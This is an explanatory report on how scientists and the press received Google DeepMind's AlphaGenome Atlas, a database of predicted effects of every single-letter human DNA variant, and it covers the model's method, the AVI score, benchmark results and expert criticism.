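# How scientists and the press received Google DeepMind's AlphaGenome Atlas in September 2026

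## What AlphaGenome Atlas is and how it predicts the effect of a DNA change

AlphaGenome Atlas (the Atlas) is a database of predictions about what would happen inside cells if a single letter of human DNA changed, such as a rise or fall in the activity of a nearby gene. It covers every possible single-letter change, about 9 billion in all. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, released it on 8 September 2026. According to the launch announcement, Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Atlas* (2026), academic researchers can search it for free on a website. The predictions come from AlphaGenome, an AI model that the company previewed in June 2025 and published in the journal Nature in January 2026.

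Nature's news service, Scientific American, Fortune, Live Science and other outlets reported the release and included geneticists' comments on how the predictions could be useful and where they should be treated with care. Much of that discussion assumes readers know what a non-coding variant is and what the model calculates.

### DNA letters, genes and variants

DNA is a long molecule made up of four kinds of chemical unit, which geneticists write as the letters A, C, G and T. It has two strands whose letters pair in a fixed way, A with T and C with G, so the sequence of one strand determines the sequence of the other. Geneticists therefore measure DNA in base pairs. An organism's genome is its full set of DNA. Google's blog post *AlphaGenome Atlas* puts the human genome at about 3 billion base pairs. Most human cells hold two copies of the genome, one from each parent, and this figure counts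 only one.

A gene is a stretch of DNA that a cell copies into RNA, a related molecule. For many genes, the cell uses the RNA as instructions for making a protein. Coding DNA, the part that specifies proteins, makes up about 2% of the genome. Scientists now know that non-coding DNA, the remaining 98%, helps control when and where genes are active, though they once dismissed much of it as "junk", according to Scientific American's *Google DeepMind unleashes new AI to investigate DNA’s ‘dark matter’*.

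Some of this control happens when proteins called transcription factors attach to short DNA sequences. They can raise or lower gene expression, meaning how much RNA or protein a cell makes from a gene. Some of these sequences lie right beside the gene, while others, known as enhancers, can lie hundreds of thousands of letters away. Cells keep much of their DNA tightly wound, and transcription factors mostly reach the parts that are open. A liver cell and a nerve cell contain the same DNA but open different parts of it, so a changed letter may affect one and not the other.

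Non-coding DNA also affects splicing. After copying a gene into RNA, the cell cuts out some pieces (introns) and joins the rest (exons). Short sequences in the RNA mark where to cut, and a DNA change that alters one of these marks can make the cell leave out an exon or cut in the wrong place. *AlphaGenome* (Avsec and Latysheva, 2025), the blog post that introduced the model, lists spinal muscular atrophy and some forms of cystic fibrosis among the diseases that splicing errors can cause.

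Geneticists describe a DNA change by comparing it with the reference genome, a standard human sequence whose current version is called GRCh38 or hg38. The reference is a convention, not the DNA of an ideally healthy person. Everyone's DNA differs from it at millions of positions, mostly without harm. Each difference is called a variant, and a variant that replaces one letter with another is a single-nucleotide variant. For example, the label "chr22: 36201698: A>C" means that at position 36,201,698 on chromosome 22, the reference has an A and the variant has a C.

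The reference genome has about 3 billion positions, and any of three other letters could replace the one at each position, which gives about 9 billion possible single-letter changes. The count includes every such change, whether or not any living person carries it. It excludes insertions and deletions of letters, but DeepMind also calculated effects for more than 100 million of those that researchers have observed in people, according to a technical walk-through of the Atlas by Switzerland Omics (2026).

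### What AlphaGenome predicts

Nobody could test 9 billion variants in a laboratory. AlphaGenome is a sequence-to-function model, a type of program built to predict laboratory results from the DNA sequence alone. *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues, Nature, 2026) is the main account of the model.

The model takes a sequence of about 1 million letters and produces 5,930 "tracks" for human DNA. A track is a series of values along the sequence, each an estimate of what one type of experiment would measure at that place in one tissue or type of cell. One track might give the amount of RNA in liver tissue, and another might show how open the DNA is in a line of blood cells. The tracks fall into 11 types, including gene expression, splicing, transcription factor binding and the folding that brings distant parts of the DNA into contact.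 Some tracks have a value for every letter, but others are coarser, such as the folding predictions, which use blocks of 2,048 letters.

The model takes a long input so that it can include distant enhancers. In one set of 471 experimentally confirmed enhancer-gene pairs, 465 had the enhancer and gene within a million letters of each other, and a shorter window would miss some of these. Including an enhancer in the window doesn't guarantee a good prediction, though. Avsec and colleagues report that the model still struggles to capture the influence of elements more than 100,000 letters away.

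DeepMind trained AlphaGenome on public data from four research projects, ENCODE, GTEx, 4D Nucleome and FANTOM5. Together, these projects measured gene expression, splicing, DNA accessibility, DNA folding and protein binding across hundreds of human and mouse cell types and tissues. The model received stretches of the reference genome, and training adjusted its parameters until its predictions came close to the measurements. To check that the model generalized, the researchers trained versions on three quarters of the genome and tested them on the remaining quarter. These versions beat the best outside model in 22 of 24 comparisons.

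In a second stage, to prepare for variants, the researchers introduced random changes into the input sequences and trained a single "student" model to reproduce the predictions of several models trained on the whole genome. The student is faster than a group of models and more reliable when the sequence differs from the reference genome.

Neither stage used a list of variants with known effects. The model learned from experimental data which sequence patterns go with, say, open DNA in liver cells. When it predicts that a variant will close that DNA, it applies those patterns to a sequence for which it had no measurement. Tests against variants with measured effects are therefore very important for judging the model. Avsec and colleagues ran 26 such tests, and AlphaGenome matched or beat the strongest outside model in 25.

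### Scoring one variant, step by step

AlphaGenome makes predictions for the reference sequence and for the same sequence with the variant in it, then summarizes the difference as a score. Google DeepMind's *How variant scoring works* explains the procedure in detail. That page now describes AlphaGenome 2, a successor that Gayoso, Latysheva and colleagues (2026) announced in *AlphaGenome 2* on 11 November 2026, two months after the Atlas, but the method of comparison is the same.

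A hypothetical variant changes a C to a T in non-coding DNA, 20,000 letters from a gene that is active in the liver. The C is part of a sequence where a liver transcription factor attaches.

1. The program extracts about a million letters of the reference genome around the variant, enough to include the gene.
2. AlphaGenome predicts all the tracks for this sequence, with the C in place.
3. It predicts them again with the T. Nothing else in the input has changed, so any difference in the output comes from that one letter.
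4. For each track the program keeps only the relevant region. For DNA accessibility this is a window of 501 letters centred on the variant. For gene expression it is the gene's exons, and for splice sites the whole gene.
5. It reduces the values in that region to one number for each sequence, or to one number per splice site, and compares the two.

With made-up values, some of the results might look like this:

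| Prediction | Reference (C) | Altered (T) | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA accessibility near the variant, liver cells | total of 799 | total of 399 | log₂(400 ÷ 800) | −1 |
| Expression of the gene, liver | average of 10 | average of 8 | ln(8.001 ÷ 10.001) | −0.22 |
| Expression of the gene, nerve cells | average of 4 | average of 4 | ln(4.001 ÷ 4.001) | 0 |
| Splice site with the largest change | probability of 0.95 | probability of 0.94 | size of the difference | 0.01 |

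The small amounts added to each value (1 for accessibility, 0.001 for expression) keep the formula defined when a prediction is zero. An accessibility score of −1 means the predicted signal has halved, and an expression score of −0.22 means predicted expression has fallen by about 20%. Splicing scores have no sign because they measure only the size of the change.

Together, the rows form the hypothesis that the variant closes a stretch of DNA in liver cells and makes the gene there somewhat less active, while nerve cells are unaffected and splicing plays little part. A biologist could test every part of this hypothesis. The table contains no information about the health of a person with the variant.

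### What the Atlas adds

AlphaGenome could already score any variant before September 2026. According to Fortune (2026), researchers had to run such a model one variant at a time or test variants in the laboratory. They also needed to do some coding to use AlphaGenome through its programming interface. SiliconANGLE gave this as the reason only about 9,000 researchers had used it.

For the Atlas, DeepMind did the calculations in advance and stored the results. Avsec and colleagues report that scoring a variant takes less than a second on one Nvidia H100, a high-end AI chip. At one second each, 9 billion variants would take a single chip about 285 years, so few academic groups could have produced the whole set. Users can now look up a variant in a web browser. Switzerland Omics counts about 27,000 separate predictions per variant on average. Each variant also has a single summary number, the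 AlphaGenome Variant Impact (AVI) score, for ranking variants by predicted impact.

Searching the Atlas therefore does not run a model. *Alphagenome Tools*, a software guide from Zitnik Lab, a Harvard research group, calls a search "a database lookup". Better models do not improve the stored scores until someone repeats the calculation. AlphaGenome 2 is more accurate for individual cell types, but *AlphaGenome 2 predicts regulatory activity and variant effects across cell states*, by Gayoso, Mottram and colleagues, uses it to score 7 million common variants, a small fraction of the 9 billion.

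Each single-letter entry in the Atlas describes one change in an otherwise standard sequence, but a person has many variants, sometimes close together, and one can alter the effect of another. Adding up entries from the Atlas would therefore not reliably give their combined effect. Researchers could in principle run AlphaGenome on a person's own sequence, but Avsec and colleagues had not tested it on personal genomes, and they describe prediction on personal genomes as a known weakness of such models.

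### Predicted effects, measured effects and disease

Reports on the Atlas often move within a sentence or two from a DNA change to its "effect" and then to an illness, which can mix up three kinds of finding. A predicted molecular effect is a model's output, like the scores in the table. A measured molecular effect is one that researchers have observed in cells or tissue. Disease occurs in a person, and geneticists call a variant pathogenic only when the combined evidence shows that it causes disease.

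In tissue samples from the GTEx project, the C version of the chromosome 22 variant mentioned earlier is associated with lower expression of a gene called APOL4. Statistical analysis gives a probability above 90% that this variant, rather than a neighbour inherited with it, is responsible. AlphaGenome also predicts lower expression. In its output, the change appears to damage a splicing mark, which would leave the cell with a faulty RNA and could explain the drop. The measurement supports the predicted drop but does not by itself confirm this explanation.

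Agreement is sometimes weaker. Avsec and colleagues compared predicted and measured effects on expression for 17,675 combinations of variant, gene and tissue from GTEx. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists have the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated, was 0.50. It fell to 0.10 when they compared only the size of the effects. Across the whole set, AlphaGenome was far better at predicting the direction of an effect than its size. The correlation between predicted and measured effects was higher, at 0.73, for variants with strong predicted effects, meaning those that scored above 99% of common variants.

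How well AlphaGenome's predictions match an experiment also depends on what the experiment measures. *Identifying severe COVID-19 risk variants modulating enhancer reporter activity in lung cells* found almost no correlation between AlphaGenome's predicted changes in RNA and the measured changes. However, the experiment tested how strongly DNA fragments switched on a reporter gene, rather than measuring a gene in its normal place.

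Linking a mutation's molecular effect to disease requires evidence beyond AlphaGenome's predictions. Earlier studies of patients with T-cell acute lymphoblastic leukaemia, a blood cancer, had found non-coding mutations near TAL1, a gene that can drive the cancer when it is too active. For one of these mutations, a small insertion, AlphaGenome predicted higher TAL1 expression in a type of early blood cell and pointed to a new binding site for a transcription factor called MYB. This matched the mechanism that laboratory work had already found, but the link to leukaemia came from the patient studies.

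A variant can also have a real molecular effect and cause no illness. The gene may matter little in the affected tissue, or the person's second copy may make enough protein. Avsec and colleagues say development and environment are also outside the model's scope. Conversely, a variant in coding DNA may ruin a protein without changing the amount of RNA or its splicing, and AlphaGenome would then predict little change. DeepMind has a separate model, AlphaMissense, for variants that alter proteins, and the AVI score draws on both models.

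An AVI score ranks variants and does not give the probability that a variant causes disease. Switzerland Omics gives the example of a score of 20, which places a variant in roughly the top 1% of single-nucleotide variants but does not mean a 99% chance that it is pathogenic. University of Exeter's *Exeter researcher pioneers AlphaGenome Atlas*, a news release about the university's part in testing the database, blurs this distinction by stating that the higher a variant's number, "the more likely it is that the variant causes disease". It is reasonable to examine a high-scoring variant sooner, but Google DeepMind's *FAQs* rule out any use of Atlas scores in clinical decisions.

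## What geneticists had said about AlphaGenome before the Atlas

The Atlas stores AlphaGenome's predictions, so earlier judgements of the model are relevant to the database too, and some of the same scientists commented on both. Scientists had two main occasions to judge the model. The first was on 25 June 2025, when DeepMind released a preprint (a paper not yet peer reviewed) and let researchers try the model for non-commercial work. The second was on 28 January 2026, when Nature published the paper. By then 3,000 scientists in 160 countries had tested the model, according to company figures in AFP's *Google unveils AI tool probing mysteries of human genome* (2026).

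Most of the scientists whom reporters quoted thought AlphaGenome was good and expected to find it useful. They disagreed about how big an advance it was, and a few doubted the data behind it.

### AlphaMissense in 2023

DeepMind's previous genetics model had met a similar response. AlphaMissense, which the company published in Science in September 2023, deals with missense mutations, the DNA changes that replace one amino acid in a protein. More than 70 million are possible, but researchers had observed only a few million. DeepMind scored them all, producing a smaller forerunner of the Atlas that rated 57% as likely to be harmless and 32% as possible causes of disease.

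Scientists compared AlphaMissense with AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. In Scientific American's *AI Tool Pinpoints Genetic Mutations That Cause Disease*, a reprint of a Nature news story, the computational biologist Arne Elofsson called AlphaMissense an advance "but not a gigantic leap forward". Joseph Marsh of the MRC Human Genetics Unit in Edinburgh agreed that it would matter less than AlphaFold. He thought it was probably the best predictor available, but that there was a good chance another would overtake it within two or three years.

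Researchers also warned about medical use. Marsh said that computer predictions played a minimal part in diagnosis, and that physicians' groups recommended using them only as supporting evidence. Axios reported in *New tool from Google's AI lab hunts for genetic disease causes* (2023) that similar tools had not been widely adopted. Yana Bromberg, a bioinformatician at Emory University, called a doctor acting on an untested prediction "my worst nightmare". Bromberg wanted evaluation through exercises such as the Critical Assessment of Genome Interpretation, which compares predictions with unreleased experimental results, so developers cannot adjust a model to fit them.

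### The first reactions to AlphaGenome

DeepMind included two outside endorsements in its June 2025 announcement of AlphaGenome. Caleb Lareau of Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center called the model "a milestone for the field" because it combined long DNA sequences as input, single-letter precision and strong test results. Marc Mansour, a haematologist at University College London, expected it to help researchers work out which non-coding variants matter in diseases like cancer. DeepMind chose both comments, so they are weak evidence of what geneticists in general thought.

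Scientific American's *DeepMind’s AlphaGenome Aims to Decode DNA’s ‘Dark Matter’* reported that university researchers and biotech start-ups were publicly enthusiastic about the model, and also listed its main limits. The subheading of Nature's news story was more reserved, describing the tool as "still in its infancy".

Peter Koo, a computational biologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, raised a more specific concern in Science and Technology Daily's *Artificial Intelligence Unveils the “Dark Matter” in DNA* (2025). Developers often train such models on data from fixed conditions, but the proteins in a cell and the chemical marks on its DNA change with time and surroundings, so the same DNA sequence can behave differently. A prediction for liver, for example, is based on the liver samples in the training data and may not hold for an inflamed or developing liver.

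### Praise and reservations in January 2026

The Nature paper drew more comment, including statements from seven researchers in *expert reaction to paper on Google DeepMind’s AlphaGenome*, which Britain's Science Media Centre compiled for journalists. The most informative came from Ben Lehner, head of generative and synthetic genomics at the Wellcome Sanger Institute, because his institute had tested the model on more than half a million new experiments. Lehner said that "it does indeed perform very well", without giving figures, but also called it "far from perfect". He attributed its flaws to the data, arguing that most biological datasets are too small and too poorly standardized for training AI, and that producing better ones is now the most important challenge.

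Lehner declared that he had some research funding from DeepMind. AFP quoted both his praise and his criticism but did not mention the funding. Its report opened by saying that outside researchers had hailed a "breakthrough", but Robert Goldstone, head of genomics at the Francis Crick Institute, was the only one it quoted using the word.

Goldstone, among the warmer commentators, thought the model had moved the technology "from theoretical interest to practical utility". He expected it to replace standard tools immediately for tasks governed by fairly rigid rules in the DNA, such as finding splice sites. He was more impressed that it could predict gene expression, because expression also depends on environmental factors that are absent from the sequence. But he warned that AlphaGenome was "not a magic bullet".

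In Science Media Centre Spain's *AlphaGenome, an AI tool from Google, predicts the impact of variations* (2026), Lluís Montoliu of Spain's National Biotechnology Centre wrote that earlier programs mostly searched for one type of regulatory element in a few thousand letters of DNA, and that AlphaGenome had turned this approach "upside down". Rivka Isaacson, a molecular biophysicist at King's College London, found the work exciting but doubted that anyone would ever fully untangle non-coding DNA. Isaacson valued the model as a source of "vast datasets to sift and scavenge for clues", much as researchers later used the Atlas.

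Xianghua Li, a geneticist also at King's, was much less enthusiastic. Li welcomed having many predictions in one system but judged each to be only as good as the best existing tools. This is consistent with DeepMind's count of 25 tests out of 26, which includes ties as well as wins. Li also wrote that the model "does not uncover new findings about genes or biology" and that no current model was reliable enough for patient care.

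Li's other complaint was that very rare variants remained hard to predict because good data on them are scarce. DeepMind had suggested almost the opposite in June 2025, when Avsec and Latysheva described the model as especially suitable for rare variants with large effects. Both views have some merit. AlphaGenome can score a variant even if it has never been found in anyone, but predictions for rare variants are harder to check. If only one family carries a variant, researchers have very few tissue samples in which to measure its effect.

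Aldo Faisal of Imperial College London wanted to treat the results as "promising rather than final" until other groups had reproduced them. Faisal also asked for evaluations with the tests fixed in advance. DeepMind had run the published comparisons itself, and a developer that chooses its own tests may unintentionally favour those that suit its model.

### How big an advance?

Opinions varied even among people who build similar models. David Kelley, a principal investigator at Calico Life Sciences, told Scientific American that the best available tests showed the field moving forward "a little bit". He called the model's long DNA input a major engineering breakthrough and the work overall "incremental but real progress". Calico belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Kelley had worked with the AlphaGenome team on an earlier model, so rivalry doesn't explain his restraint.

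Anshul Kundaje, a computational biologist at Stanford University, told Science News that AlphaGenome was "quite a leap forward in its overall utility." Smithsonian magazine's *Google Researchers Say Their New A.I. Tool AlphaGenome Can Help Decode* repeated the comment. He and Kelley may not disagree much, since Kelley was talking about test scores and Kundaje about usefulness. A model that is only slightly more accurate than each specialist tool can still save a lot of work if it replaces a dozen of them.

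Koo called the model "an engineering marvel" in an interview with The New York Times (2026), but saw it as one step of many. Mark Gerstein, a computational biologist at Yale, told the newspaper, "This is not AlphaFold, and it's not going to win the Nobel Prize," though he expected to add it to his own tools. Some scientists had likewise considered AlphaMissense the best model of its kind but ranked it well below AlphaFold.

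### Doubts about the training data

Steven Salzberg, a computational biologist at Johns Hopkins University, told The New York Times about AI programs like AlphaGenome, "I see no value in them at all right now." He mainly objected that their developers trust the training data too much. Cells sometimes cut RNA at places that serve no purpose, and specialists disagree about which splice sites are real. After 25 years of work, Salzberg said, the field still has no agreed "gold-standard set".

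If a catalogue contains false splice sites, a model can score well by reproducing them, so high scores may not justify the praise for AlphaGenome's splicing predictions. The catalogues are still changing. The biochemist Larry Moran compared releases of GENCODE, the gene catalogue that DeepMind used, in *Will AlphaGenome from Google DeepMind help us understand the human genome?* (2026), a post on his blog Sandwalk. Release 46 lists 89,581 RNA versions of protein-coding genes, and release 49 lists 211,446.

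Moran objected more broadly that databases such as ENCODE mix functional DNA with stretches where proteins attach without serving any purpose. He believes that about 90% of the human genome is junk. He guessed wrongly that AlphaGenome compares sequences with a reference genome labelled with known functions. It actually predicts the results of experiments, but his objection still applies. Experiments detect a protein attaching to DNA even when this has no consequence for the body, and a model trained on such experiments will learn to predict it.

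Moran proposed using the genomes of more than 500,000 people to see which positions tolerate mutations. Natural selection tends to remove harmful variants, so positions that matter should vary less. A reader replied that some enhancers keep working even as their sequence changes, citing a study in which only about 10% of mouse heart enhancers had a recognizable counterpart in chicken DNA. Moran answered that the other 90% were probably not true regulatory sites.

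Lehner's tests partly answer Salzberg's criticism. A model that performs well on new experiments must have learned more than the errors in old catalogues, which makes "no value at all" hard to defend. The tests do less to answer Moran's criticism, because a model can accurately predict molecular activity that makes no difference to health.

### Why distant effects are hard to predict

From the start, DeepMind acknowledged several weaknesses, including the model's difficulty with elements more than 100,000 letters from a gene. Mansour, who had spent years studying the leukaemia mutations near the gene TAL1, found AlphaGenome's predictions for them "quite mind-blowing". But he told The New York Times that its predictions weaken with distance from a gene. The TAL1 mutations are only about 8,000 letters from the gene, so the model's success with them doesn't show how well it works at 200,000.

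Even when the input includes a distant enhancer, the model has to work out which gene the enhancer controls. An enhancer can skip the nearest gene and act on another if the DNA folds to bring them together, and the folding differs between cell types. A million letters contain about 500 billion pairs of positions, and very few of those pairs matter to any particular gene. *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics* (Nagai, Murphy and colleagues, 2026), a review from Koo's laboratory, says that models that can connect any two positions typically need more training data than simpler ones. Yet experiments have sampled only a tiny fraction of possible DNA sequences.

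The available data are also limited because RNA measurements show how active a gene is, but not which surrounding stretches of DNA made it so. To find out, researchers can disable an enhancer in living cells and see which genes respond. In *Predicting non-coding variant effects with AlphaGenome*, Murphy, Nagai and Koo (2026) listed rigorous testing against such experiments among the work still to be done.

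### Differences between cell types

Avsec and Latysheva also wanted the model to capture more of what is specific to a cell type or tissue. Kristian Helin, chief executive of The Institute of Cancer Research in London, told the Science Media Centre that AlphaGenome predicted overall gene expression well, but that differences between cell types remained a challenge.

Nagai and colleagues explain how a model can do well on one and badly on the other. Many genes perform basic tasks that all cells need, and cells of every type control them in much the same way. During training, a model can greatly reduce its total error by learning these shared patterns. The patterns that distinguish two closely related cell types contribute little to the total error, so training does less to make the model learn them. Its average score can be high even if it often misses the differences that explain why a variant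 affects one tissue and not another.

### Why predictions for individual people are hard

DeepMind also conceded from the start that it had not designed the model for personal genomes. Katherine Pollard, a data scientist at Gladstone Institutes in San Francisco, considered the model "state of the art" but told The New York Times that assessing all of a patient's variants together was "a much, much harder problem". She said researchers would have to solve it before using such a model in health care.

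Part of the difficulty comes from the training. The model learned from the reference genome, so it mostly learned to predict how activity differs from one place in the genome to another, and those differences can be enormous. The differences between two people at the same place are much smaller. Nagai and colleagues find that models that do well on unfamiliar parts of the genome are inconsistent at predicting the effects of genetic variation.

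Errors in the size of each variant's effect can also make a model wrong about the direction of their combined effect, even when it gets each variant's direction right. Suppose a person has two variants near a gene, and a model predicts that one lowers the gene's expression by 20% and the other raises it by 10%. If the two act independently, the predicted expression is 0.8 × 1.1 = 0.88 of the usual level, a fall of 12%. If the second variant really raises expression by 30%, the true figure is 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04, a rise of 4%.

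Variants may not act independently. If one has already destroyed the site where a protein attaches, a second in the same site may change nothing. The effect of two variants can also depend on whether they are on the same copy of a chromosome. Twenty variants near a gene can occur in more than a million combinations, too many to measure one by one.

Avsec told Scientific American that predicting disease from the genome was extremely hard and that AlphaGenome could not "magically" do it. He thought it was useful for narrowing down which mutations to investigate. But the model can predict no effect for a variant that has one, so a researcher who discards every low-scoring variant may discard the cause of the disease. DeepMind was working on better ways to report how uncertain each prediction is.

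## What DeepMind claimed on 8 September 2026 and the evidence it gave

Avsec had recommended AlphaGenome for narrowing down which mutations to investigate. DeepMind claimed that the Atlas now let researchers do this across the whole genome, and it published several tests in support. On the same day it released an announcement on its website, a shorter post on Google's blog, and a preprint by Jun Cheng, Kyle Taylor, Lauren Nicolaisen and colleagues. Pushmeet Kohli, who heads its AI for science team, also briefed reporters. News reports of the launch drew on this material.

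Google DeepMind called the Atlas "the most comprehensive catalogue of how genetic mutations affect molecular biology" and described the AVI score as "best-in-class" on many tests. In Fortune's *Google DeepMind publishes AI-powered predictions for the effect of all 9 billion*, Kahn (2026) quoted Kohli as saying that researchers anywhere could now reach a full map of human genetic variation "by simply opening a browser". Switzerland Omics points out, however, that looking up stored scores is not new. CADD, a ranking tool from 2014, already scored every possible single-letter change. The Atlas adds predictions of which molecular process each change affects and in which cells.

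### Nine billion variants and a petabyte of data

DeepMind could score every possible single-letter change, but there are far too many possible insertions and deletions to score them all. A 10-letter insertion can have about a million different sequences (4¹⁰) at every position in the genome. DeepMind therefore scored only short insertions and deletions that researchers had already observed in people, more than 100 million in total. It took these from gnomAD, a public collection of variants from many sequencing projects, and from two large health studies, UK Biobank and the American programme All of Us.

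Switzerland Omics counts about 12,000 of the roughly 27,000 predictions per variant as "active-allele" scores, which record how strong a signal is. The other 15,000 or so predict how much the variant changes a signal.

Google DeepMind says the dataset is 1 petabyte (10¹⁵ bytes), more than 30 times the size of its database of AlphaFold protein structures. This agrees with the other figures, since nine billion variants with 27,000 predictions each make about 243 trillion numbers, which leaves roughly 4 bytes for each, a standard size for storing a decimal number. Insertions and deletions add only about 1%. Researchers who just want to rank variants need much less data. The AVI scores take up 88.5 gigabytes, and the splicing scores and score explanations bring the total to 393 gigabytes, about 0.04% of the petabyte.

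AlphaGenome's design made the calculation practical. One run produces every track, so DeepMind did not need separate runs for each tissue or experiment, and it needed only the single student model. One H100 chip could still have taken centuries, but no variant's score depends on another's, so the work can be split across any number of chips. At one second per variant, 1,000 H100s would finish in about 104 days and 10,000 in about 10 days.

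### What goes into the AVI score

Nobody can read 27,000 numbers for each of the millions of variants in a patient's genome. DeepMind therefore trained a second, much smaller model to produce the AVI score. Switzerland Omics lists its 18 inputs:

| Input | Number | Information it carries |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGenome predictions | 10 | One summary per type of experiment, covering DNA accessibility, protein binding, RNA levels, splicing and so on |
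| AlphaMissense score | 1 | Predicted harm from replacing one amino acid with another |
| Protein-disruption labels | 3 | Whether the variant cuts short or garbles a protein, removes its start signal or removes its stop signal |
| Conservation measures | 2 | How little this position differs between mammal species |
| Variant type | 2 | Whether the variant is an insertion or a deletion |

The ten AlphaGenome summaries do not distinguish between tissues, so a user who wants to know whether a high-scoring variant acts in the liver or the brain has to check the underlying predictions.

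If nearly all mammals have the same letter at a position in the genome, that position is probably important. Moran wanted to apply the same reasoning to human genomes. Google DeepMind described the score as condensing the predictions of AlphaGenome and AlphaMissense, and mentioned conservation across species only in a figure caption. Comparisons between species account for part of the score's success on non-coding DNA, but readers of the announcement could easily have credited all of it to AlphaGenome.

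### What the AVI score learned to predict

DeepMind trained the score on how common variants are in gnomAD, rather than on variants that doctors had judged harmful or harmless. For each variant, the researchers took a cautious estimate of its frequency in the ancestry group where it is most common. They labelled the variant "proxy impactful" if the estimate was below 0.1% (1 in 1,000 copies of the chromosome) and "proxy neutral" otherwise.

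The reasoning is that people with a seriously harmful variant have fewer children on average, so the variant stays rare. But most rare variants are probably harmless and rare only because they arose recently. The label is therefore wrong for many variants, and training works only because harmful ones make up a larger share of the rare group than of the common one. The method also favours harm that occurs early in life, because a variant that causes severe childhood disease will rarely spread, while one that raises the risk of dementia at 80 may spread quite freely. Switzerland Omics calls the 0.1% cut-off pragmatic but somewhat arbitrary, since frequency varies continuously.

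Frequency also depends on how often a mutation occurs. Some letter changes are much more common than others, especially C to T where the next letter is G, so a model could predict frequency from the type of mutation without learning anything about harm. To prevent this, DeepMind balanced the two groups within each of 96 classes of mutation, which combine 6 kinds of letter change (counting the two DNA strands as equivalent) with 16 combinations of neighbouring letters.

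The model that learned from these labels is close to a simple weighted sum:

raw score = (fixed weights × inputs) + (weights for this variant × inputs) + adjustment for insertions and deletions

The fixed weights are the same for every variant. A small neural network sets the second group of weights from all the variant's inputs, so one piece of evidence can change how much another counts. For example, a predicted splicing change might count for more at a well-conserved position. Each part also includes a constant. DeepMind trained many versions of this model, selected six and averaged their results.

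The published score converts this raw value to a rank:

AVI = −10 × log₁₀(share of single-nucleotide variants that score at least as high)

A score of 10 therefore puts a variant in the top 10%, a score of 20 in the top 1%, and a score of 30 in the top 0.1%. The top 0.1% still contains about 9 million variants, so a score of 30 is unusual but not enough on its own to count as a finding.

### How the Atlas explains a score

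Every AVI score comes with "feature attributions", which divide the score among the 18 inputs. DeepMind calculated them with SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory. The rule adds the inputs one at a time, records how much each one changes the score, and averages each input's changes over every possible order.

Suppose a model has only two inputs and its score starts at 0. With splicing alone the score is 3, with conservation alone it is 1, and with both it is 6. Splicing adds 3 if it comes first and 5 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 4. Conservation adds 1 or 3, so its share is 2. The shares add up to the full score of 6.

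This breakdown lets a biologist quickly see whether to test RNA, protein binding or the protein itself. But it explains how the model calculated its result, and the biology may differ. If AlphaGenome wrongly predicts a splicing change, the breakdown will still attribute the result to splicing. The method also has to split the attribution between two inputs that carry much of the same information, as a splicing prediction and conservation may at an important splice site.

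### Telling pathogenic variants from harmless ones

DeepMind ran its broadest test of the score on ClinVar, a public database in which laboratories record whether they consider a variant pathogenic or benign. A good program ranks the pathogenic variants above the benign ones.

DeepMind measured this with the area under the precision-recall curve. Going down the ranked list, recall is the share of all pathogenic variants found so far, and precision is the share of the variants passed so far that really are pathogenic. The area is the average precision as recall rises from 0 to 1. A perfect ranking gets 1, and a random one gets roughly the share of pathogenic variants in the set. That share differs between categories, so the figures below allow comparisons within a row but not between rows. Google DeepMind reported these results for single-letter changes:

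| Position of the variant | AVI | Best rival | Rival's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introns | 0.76 | 0.44 | GPN-Star-V |
| Coding DNA, protein unchanged | 0.57 | 0.35 | CADD |
| End of the RNA, after the protein instructions | 0.50 | 0.18 | GPN-Star-M |
| Coding DNA, protein changed | 0.90 | 0.86 | GPN-Star-V |
| Start of the RNA, before the protein instructions | 0.26 | 0.27 | GPN-Star-V |

GPN-Star is a family of models that learn from the genomes of many species. AVI's lead over it is small for changes to proteins, where AlphaMissense and conservation already provided much of the information. The lead is large for introns and the end of the RNA, which supports DeepMind's main claim about non-coding DNA. AVI came second at the start of the RNA, where neither program did well.

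All five categories lie inside genes, so the results show little about enhancers in the long stretches between genes, which earlier commentators had considered the harder problem. Kahn reports that Avsec acknowledged this weakness at the briefing, saying that AlphaGenome does well on splicing and on promoters, the control sequences beside a gene's starting point, but can miss other variants, particularly in enhancers.

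#### Is the ClinVar test circular?

A test is circular if the same information goes into both the prediction and the answer used to check it. AVI avoids the most obvious form of this problem because it did not use ClinVar's classifications or conservation as training labels. But the laboratories that submit to ClinVar consider how common a variant is, how well conserved its position is and predictions from older programs. Switzerland Omics warns that this overlap can leave some circularity even after researchers remove every variant that appears in both the training and test sets.

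If 2% of people carry a variant, a laboratory will usually classify it as benign for a severe rare disease, because the disease would otherwise be much more common. DeepMind trained AVI to give frequent variants low scores. When AVI gives such a variant a low score, the score matches the laboratory's classification in ClinVar partly because both depend on how common the variant is.

How much this matters is unclear. Conservation probably helps AVI's rivals about as much as it helps AVI, so it does not easily explain the wide gap for introns. Training on human frequencies, however, gives AVI an advantage over models that learn only from comparisons between species. The ClinVar results are good evidence that AVI ranks known variants well, but weaker evidence of how far ahead it would be on variants that nobody has classified.

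Experiments in cells avoid most of this problem. In a saturation genome-editing screen, researchers make nearly every possible single-letter change in a stretch of DNA in living cells and measure the effects, so the results don't depend on frequency or conservation. Switzerland Omics reports that DeepMind compared several programs on ten such screens that it had kept out of training, and that AVI's ranking agreed best with the measurements in eight. AVI also uses AlphaMissense and conservation, so this result can't be credited entirely to AlphaGenome either.

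### Finding the cause of a patient's disease

Good results on ClinVar do not guarantee good results with patients. Laboratories have already singled out the variants in ClinVar, but in a patient the program has to find one cause among millions. DeepMind tested this with the GREGoR Consortium, an American research group that studies unexplained rare genetic disorders. The researchers took cases the consortium had already solved, ranked each patient's variants by AVI score and checked where the known cause appeared. Kahn reports that the known cause was in the top 50 in 29.5% of cases, compared with 12.5% for CADD.

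AVI ranked the cause among the top 50 variants in about 30% of cases, more than twice the 12.5% for CADD, a standard tool. A laboratory that checked only AVI's top 50 would still have missed most of the diagnoses. Laboratories can also shorten the list by looking for genes that fit the symptoms or comparing the patient's DNA with the parents', and a better ranking would make these methods more effective.

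The comparison with CADD may make AVI look better than a comparison with GPN-Star would, because GPN-Star beat CADD in most of the ClinVar categories above. Solved cases may also differ from unsolved ones, because researchers solved them with the methods of the time, which work best on coding DNA. The unsolved cases could therefore be harder for every program, and they could include more of the non-coding variants for which DeepMind built the Atlas.

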